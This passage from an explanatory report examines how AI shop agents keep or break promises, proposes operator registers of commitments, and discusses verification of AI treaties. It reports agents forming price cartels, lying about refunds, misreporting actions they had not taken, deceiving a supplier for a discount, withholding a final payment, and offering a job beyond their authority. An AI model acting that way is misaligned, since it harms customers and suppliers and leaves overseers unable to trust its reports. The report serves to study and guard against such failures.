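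Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all formed cartels and lied about refunds. In game-theoretic terms, an agent might treat rivals differently from customers because a rival can retaliate by cutting its prices the next day, while a customer who is owed for a snack can do little. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring how long the agents kept to each pact and whether they undercut it near the end of the year, when retaliation no longer matters.

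### Measures an operator can take

The best-supported way to help agents keep their promises is to have the surrounding program store a list of open promises outside the context window. In compaction tests by Wang and colleagues, separate lists preserved more than 90% of standing instructions. A separate list also helped Zhao and Wu's agent stop missing errands from earlier days. Neither test involved a promise to a customer or a rival.

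The program should maintain the register, because agents' own notes can become disorganized. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and collected a dozen overlapping notes, including "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN". If two notes conflict on whether the shop still owes a refund, the agent may act on the wrong one. A program can give each promise a single entry and log every change to it.

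A register helps only if something makes the agent use it. The program can check it before any consequential action, such as a large payment, a price change or the sale of reserved stock. The evidence for this is indirect. Claudius gave more realistic quotes when it had to look up the facts first, but that check happened when it made a promise, not when the promise fell due. Luna acted on its policy after a person told it to search its memory. Seymour Cash's record suggests that a second copy of the same model is a poor checker, so ordinary code should do the checking wherever it can.

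Operators can also limit what an agent may promise. Claudius once offered an employee a job as its security guard at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's legal minimum. A program could block any message offering a job, a long-term price or a payment above a set amount until a person approves it.

The three fixes that Tang and colleagues tried can reduce impossible promises, but their checker has a gap that matters for a register. It looks for a call to a suitable tool without comparing the details, so a model that promises a reminder for 9 a.m. and sets it for 9 p.m. would pass. Tang and colleagues also point out that an agent can't commit somebody else on its own, so "A colleague will call you back" is an empty commitment unless the agent can pass the request to one, for example by opening a ticket.

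Giving notice before changing an agreement has been tested the least of these measures. The program could delay any action that conflicts with an open promise until the other side has received a message and had time to reply. Cash announced that the onion deal was off, but only after a person had objected. Nobody seems to have measured whether agents give notice when they would gain by keeping quiet.

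Finally, operators should test an agent for as long as they intend to run it. Opus 4.8 did much better in the simulated year at its "High" reasoning setting than at "Max", a difference that a short test would have missed. Andon Labs suspects that memory is the reason, because at "Max" the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens, and the program had to summarise the model's history more than twice as often. This explanation is uncertain, and Fable 5 performed about equally well at every setting.

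The test should also include the end of the job. GPT-5.6 Sol usually paid the caterer every instalment except the last, so a trial that stopped a week early would have made it look reliable. A few runs aren't enough either, because an agent that cheats in one run out of three has about a 13% chance of not cheating in any of five runs.

### One entry from promise to discharge

Suppose an office shop sells Dana 40 printed T-shirts for $720. The register entry uses the six parts of a promise:

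- **Debtor:** the company that owns the shop
- **Creditor:** Dana
- **Action:** deliver 40 shirts
- **Condition:** Dana pays and approves the design
- **Window:** by 28 March
- **Release:** only by Dana, in writing

| Date | What happens | Status of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The program confirms that the supplier can meet the date, and the agent makes the promise | Waiting for payment and approval |
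| 5 March | Dana pays and approves the design | Due by 28 March |
| 12 March | A colleague says that Dana no longer wants the shirts. The agent asks Dana, who does | Unchanged |
| 19 March | Another customer offers $900 for the same shirts. The program finds the entry and blocks the sale | Unchanged |
| 24 March | The supplier reports a delay. The agent offers Dana $50 back if she will wait until 4 April | Change proposed, still due by 28 March |
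| 25 March | Dana accepts | Due by 4 April, with a second entry for the $50 |
| 3 April | Dana confirms that the shirts and the $50 have arrived | Both entries discharged |

The agent needs Dana's confirmation or a delivery record to close the entry. Its own report that it has delivered the shirts isn't enough, because agents sometimes report actions they haven't taken. The agent also can't accept the colleague's word on 12 March, a mistake that models often made in the office chat that Wei and colleagues simulated. Claudius similarly believed an employee who claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the CEO agent.

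If Dana had refused the new date, the promise would have stayed due on 28 March, and the shop would have broken it. The log would show that the supplier was late and that the agent had warned Dana, so nobody would mistake the broken promise for a betrayal. The log also records the promise's age at delivery as 31 days counting from the sale and nine days counting from the renegotiation.

In a strategy game, the entry for Yellow's pact would list every territory that Blue holds, and the program would show Yellow the entry before accepting an attack on any of them. The program would not need to block the attack. If Yellow still attacks after seeing the entry, researchers can rule out forgetting as the cause.

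### What these measures cost

Tight limits lead to extra refusals, as strict instructions did in the small models that Tang and colleagues tested. Claudius's look-ups led to higher prices and longer waits, which may drive away some of a shop's customers even if its old quotes were unrealistic.

A register can also make an agent too rigid. An agent that must perform every listed promise might have gone through with the onion contract despite the law. It would also keep a price-fixing pact, and a program that blocked every price cut below the agreed level would make the cartel more stable. Operators therefore need a list of deals that the agent may never make, and a way for a person to cancel an entry that turns out to be unlawful or harmful. The agent shouldn't be able to cancel entries itself, because it could then drop any promise that had become inconvenient.

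Less scrupulous partners can exploit an agent that keeps its word, as happened when the Llama agents cooperated with players that did not cooperate. Suppliers that accept promises without checking them are also vulnerable. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut from a supplier by claiming to buy more than 500 units a month exclusively from it. Opus 4.6 had also ordered from competitors, and it placed only one more order.

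Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessor but sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Its honesty probably didn't cause the losses, because it also often left its machine mostly empty and charged too much for drinks. GPT-5.5 paid its refunds and still made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena. An honest agent can protect itself by making conditional promises, such as agreeing to pay suppliers only on delivery.

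### Who answers for an agent's promise

A company usually backs the agent's commitments. Luna chose the staff of Andon Market, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. If Luna forgets to pay them, they can claim their wages from Andon Labs.

Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

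The tribunal found that the airline had been negligent in letting its chatbot mislead a passenger. It didn't decide that a chatbot's promise creates a contract, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The passenger had also relied on the statement in good faith, and it is harder to argue that the Anthropic employees who were trying to trick Claudius did the same. Someone who knows that a shop agent can't hire staff has a weak claim to a job it offers.

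If two companies' agents fix prices, the companies could face claims from customers or competition authorities even if no person at either company knew about the deal. They would need records to find out what their agents had agreed to. A register of agents' promises would help with this and with ordinary disputes, especially if the customer receives a copy of the entry when the agent makes the promise.

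## What the evidence means for verifying AI treaties

A customer who gets bad information from a company's agent can go to a tribunal. A state that catches another state breaking a treaty usually has to respond by itself or with allies, so it needs to notice the breach early. How much the evidence from games can help depends on who makes the promise, and three kinds of agreement are easy to confuse:

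| Kind of agreement | Example | Who makes the promise | What games with AI agents can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| States limit AI | Two states agree not to train models above a certain size | Governments, which must then control their companies | Very little directly |
| States use agents to negotiate or carry out an agreement | An agent compiles the list of data centres that a treaty requires | Governments, but the agent does the work | Whether agents forget, misread or ignore old duties |
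| Agents make agreements themselves | Two shopkeeping agents agree on prices | The agents, although their owners may be liable | How the agents treat such deals |

The theory behind the games applies to treaties, since any player compares what it gains from a breach with what it loses afterwards, and under a treaty that loss depends on whether anyone finds out. Experiments with language models cannot show whether the US or Chinese government would keep a promise to limit AI, because no governments or companies took part.

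### How arms control catches cheating

Nuclear verification starts with declarations, in which each state lists its nuclear material and sites. The IAEA, the international agency that inspects nuclear sites, aims to verify that these declarations are correct and complete (IAEA, 2013). Inspectors can check correctness by comparing a declaration with what they find at the listed sites. Completeness is harder to check because they have to rule out sites that aren't listed.

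Inspectors also have to find a violation soon enough for others to act. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded in the 1980s that the only verification standard that had proved workable was the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. *SALT II*, an American paper on the missile treaty of that name, calls verification adequate if timely discovery is likely enough to deter a significant violation.

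The pact condition shows how much timing matters. Suppose a state gets 3 per turn from keeping a treaty, 5 per turn from cheating in secret, and 1 per turn once the others find out and retaliate. If they find out after k turns, keeping the treaty is at least as good when

dᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

where d is again the chance of another turn. With discovery after one turn, d has to be at least 0.5. It has to be at least 0.87 if discovery takes five turns, and 0.93 if it takes ten. A treaty that would hold under quick detection can therefore fail under slow detection, even if the inspectors always find the violation in the end.

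Consequences are the least reliable step. The IAEA can't punish violators and mainly refers violations to states, usually through the UN Security Council. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, the meaning of "non-compliance" was still disputed more than 35 years after the agency adopted its model agreement, and Iran tried to exploit inconsistencies in how the agency had reported other cases. States may also be unwilling to accuse each other. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies nuclear disarmament, notes that states tend not to demand special inspections of a violator with a powerful patron.

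Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, finds scant evidence that the IAEA has ever prevented a diversion of nuclear material. That is a serious criticism, but successful deterrence would also leave little evidence. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2009), no agreement is fully verifiable. It proposes asking whether detection is better than concealment, whether verification suits the other side's record and the harm a breach could do, and whether anyone could undo the damage in time.

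### Finding the chips

Most proposals for AI treaties apply this approach to the specialised chips that train and run large models. Chips are easier to count than data or algorithms, and few companies can make them. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and divide the work into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the first two tasks to be technically feasible, because inspectors could shut down a monitored site and governments could halt production at the few factories involved. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as sites get smaller.

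The table compares hidden sites of three sizes, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The times assume that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed. The two limits are the strictest and the loosest that the proposals set for a single training run:

| Size of site | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
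|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | A large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of that size | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 H100s | Nothing distinctive on a 12-metre container | 10 months | 790 years |

A hidden site of 10,000 chips could exceed the strict limit over a weekend, but would be little help in exceeding the loose one. However, better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so a limit that is safe today may have to be lowered. The strict limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would also require monitoring of clusters of more than 16 H100s. Satellites are unlikely to find a site that small, so enforcement would depend on sales records, informants and intelligence.

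The chips already in use are also a problem. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest could be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, roughly enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

The estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres with at least 10,000 H100s comes from a single study. Its image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, which is about what 10,000 H100s draw, and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But none of this accounts for deliberate concealment. If sites are deliberately concealed, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden ones with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

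### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to learn what the chips are computing, ideally without seeing trade secrets or military data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

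Inspectors can check the records of a training run much as auditors check a company's accounts. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and declares a run that would have used 80% of their capacity over three months, the operator has to explain the other 20%. Inspectors can also rerun parts of the declared work on chips that both sides trust and compare the results. A dishonest operator might falsify the records later, so Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording a short digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves the building. If the operator later gave an auditor altered data, its fingerprint would not match the recorded one. The system is still a design, but they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

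Power use can reveal a hidden training run because training repeats the same step, giving the power draw a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect this rhythm even when the operator claims to be running only finished models. The best evasion method escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day. It also needed 93% more computation for the same result, so a cheat with 10,000 chips would get the useful work of about 5,200.

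*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods instead. It suggests making inspections less intrusive by checking only a random sample of chips for tampering with their monitoring. In a large data centre, a sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip if 1% have been altered, but only a 26% chance if 0.1% have.

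Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates them and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year, and the draft treaty would offer informants asylum and void any contract that forbids them to speak. But Baker and colleagues consider the programmes' effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The chip features, taps and sensors could give firmer evidence, but developers will probably still be able to circumvent them until researchers make substantial progress.

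In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Verification would require special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, checked by both sides, to analyse sensitive records.

Some objections would remain even with better hardware. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. A state could also obey a limit on training and still release a dangerous model, because nobody knows exactly which technical rules would prevent the harm. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyse what should happen to a violator after detection, which is where nuclear verification has had some of its worst difficulties.

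### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments are still far from a treaty of this kind. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release. However, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

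After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a limit on training or a right to inspect anything.

Both promises are hard to check. The incident channel is meant to let either side warn the other, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements don't explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The quoted statements only promise to set up the channel, so a government that kept quiet about an incident would not clearly have broken its word. The promise about military decisions belongs to the category that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify. They rate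 the prospects for verification as very limited today and still limited after five years of work. By early December 2026 the promises were between two and ten weeks old, so it is too early to look for a record of compliance.

### A ten-year duty and a new model

Suppose a treaty requires each member to file a quarterly report for ten years listing all its data centres above 10 megawatts. One member's foreign ministry has an AI agent gather figures from power companies and chip importers and draft each report. After two years, the ministry replaces the agent's model with a newer one.

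The state made the promise, so it still owes the other 32 reports. The new model, however, knows only what it finds in the files. Say that in the first year, the members agreed at a meeting that chips in storage don't count until six months after delivery. If the old model's notes say only "exclude stored chips", the new one may leave out a full warehouse for the next eight years. The ministry should therefore keep, outside any model's own notes:

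- the treaty and all amendments
- every agreed interpretation in full, with its date and who accepted it
- duties that aren't due yet, such as reporting a site now under construction
- the source of each figure in past reports, and any corrections
- a list of who may change or close an entry

Even with careful records, an agreement can be lost when one model replaces another. If the ministry changes models every two years, there are four handovers in ten years. If each handover has a 5% chance of losing the agreement about stored chips, the chance of losing it within those ten years is about 19%.

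Software and people should check different parts of the work. An ordinary program can check that a report went out on time, as with an operator's register of promises. An official should sign the report, and inspectors from the treaty organisation should check whether it is correct and complete. A second agent, built on a different model, could help look for errors.

If a data centre is missing from the report, the ministry can blame the agent, and other members can't easily tell whether the agent made a mistake or the state is hiding the site. The treaty could hold the state responsible either way but allow, say, 14 days for corrections after a query. A state that made an honest mistake could easily add the site, while a state that was hiding it would have to reveal it or give a second false answer, which is much harder to blame on software.

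The old model's results, good or bad, are a poor guide to the new one, because an update may change how a model behaves. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, apparently stopped lying about refunds in Andon Labs' simulated shops. Even for the old model, eight correct reports out of eight are weak evidence, because a model that got 31% of its reports wrong would still have a 5% chance of getting eight right in a row.

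Evidence about the rest of the system, such as whether the program detects a late report, does carry over to the new model. To test the new model, the ministry can have it redo the eight old reports from the original data, then run it through simulated decades that include awkward cases, such as a foreign official claiming that the reporting duty has lapsed or an importer's figures revealing an embarrassing site. The ministry can also run the two models side by side for a few quarters before retiring the old one. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, likewise argue that strong results from a single test aren't enough for foreign policy, because developers keep updating the models. They recommend checking the steps of the work and repeating the checks over time.

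The same problem would affect AI inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an AI system could examine secret data and release only the verdict. Both sides would have to trust it to reveal nothing else, and would need to retest it after every update.

Replacing the model would be more disruptive if the agent, rather than its owner, were the party to an agreement. Suppose two AI agents that run shops have agreed on prices, and one shop's owner then installs a new model. It isn't obvious that the new model is bound by the old one's promise, or that punishing it for the old one's breach would deter anyone. The agreement is safer if the owner is responsible for it, because the owner stays the same when the model changes.

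### From board games to treaties

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that an agent's conduct in a game predicts its conduct under a treaty. The game Diplomacy has one winner, and its players accept lying as part of play. People who betray an ally in the game often keep their commitments outside it, so a model that betrays an ally may simply have understood the rules. Treaty partners, by contrast, expect to deal with each other for decades, and both can gain from the treaty. Pozniak and Sania add that the possible moves in real foreign policy are unlimited, and that negotiators can dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules.

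The promises in the games also covered shorter periods than treaties do. Even the catering contracts ran for only 11 simulated weeks. Payne's simulated nuclear crises, the closest in subject to statecraft, mainly tested whether agents did what they had announced for that same turn.

Some of these differences make real treaties look less safe than games. Everyone can see the orders in Diplomacy, whereas a state might hide a breach for years. DeepMind's sanctions worked among agents that noticed every broken contract, so they would probably work less well where inspectors miss some. The effect of higher stakes is less clear. Multiplying every payoff in the pact condition by ten doesn't affect whether it holds, because only the ratio between payoffs matters. Higher stakes make a treaty more fragile if cheating could bring a decisive advantage, but more stable if they mainly increase everyone's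 losses when the treaty collapses.

The case for using games is that states can't rehearse a real crisis and there is little other evidence. Pozniak and Sania screened the titles or abstracts of 79,954 papers and found only 12 that evaluated AI for foreign policy, directly or through a stand-in. They think simplified tests can mislead when used to measure diplomatic judgment but are still useful for limited tasks. Two such tasks are remembering a duty when it comes due and refusing a release from somebody who has no right to give one.

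Findings about lapses in games probably apply to treaties better than findings about betrayal. An agent forgets a pact because of how its memory works, so a ministry that used the same model with the same kind of summaries would have the same problem. Betrayal depends much more on what the agent has been told to achieve. In the catering test, changing the instructions alone sharply reduced breaches. A ministry would presumably give its agent stricter instructions than "maximise your payoff", so betrayal rates from games poorly predict its behaviour. They are more useful as a warning about what could happen if the instructions reward winning at any cost.

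A game could resemble a treaty much more closely than Diplomacy does. Three players might build up computing power over 40 rounds, declare it each round and share a benefit as long as all stay below a limit. They could spend resources to hide some of their computing power or to inspect each other, and they could punish violators. No player would win by ruining the others. In half of the games, the experimenter would replace one player's model in round 8 and give the new model only its predecessor's files. Comparing the two groups would show how many more old promises are lost when the model that made them is replaced.
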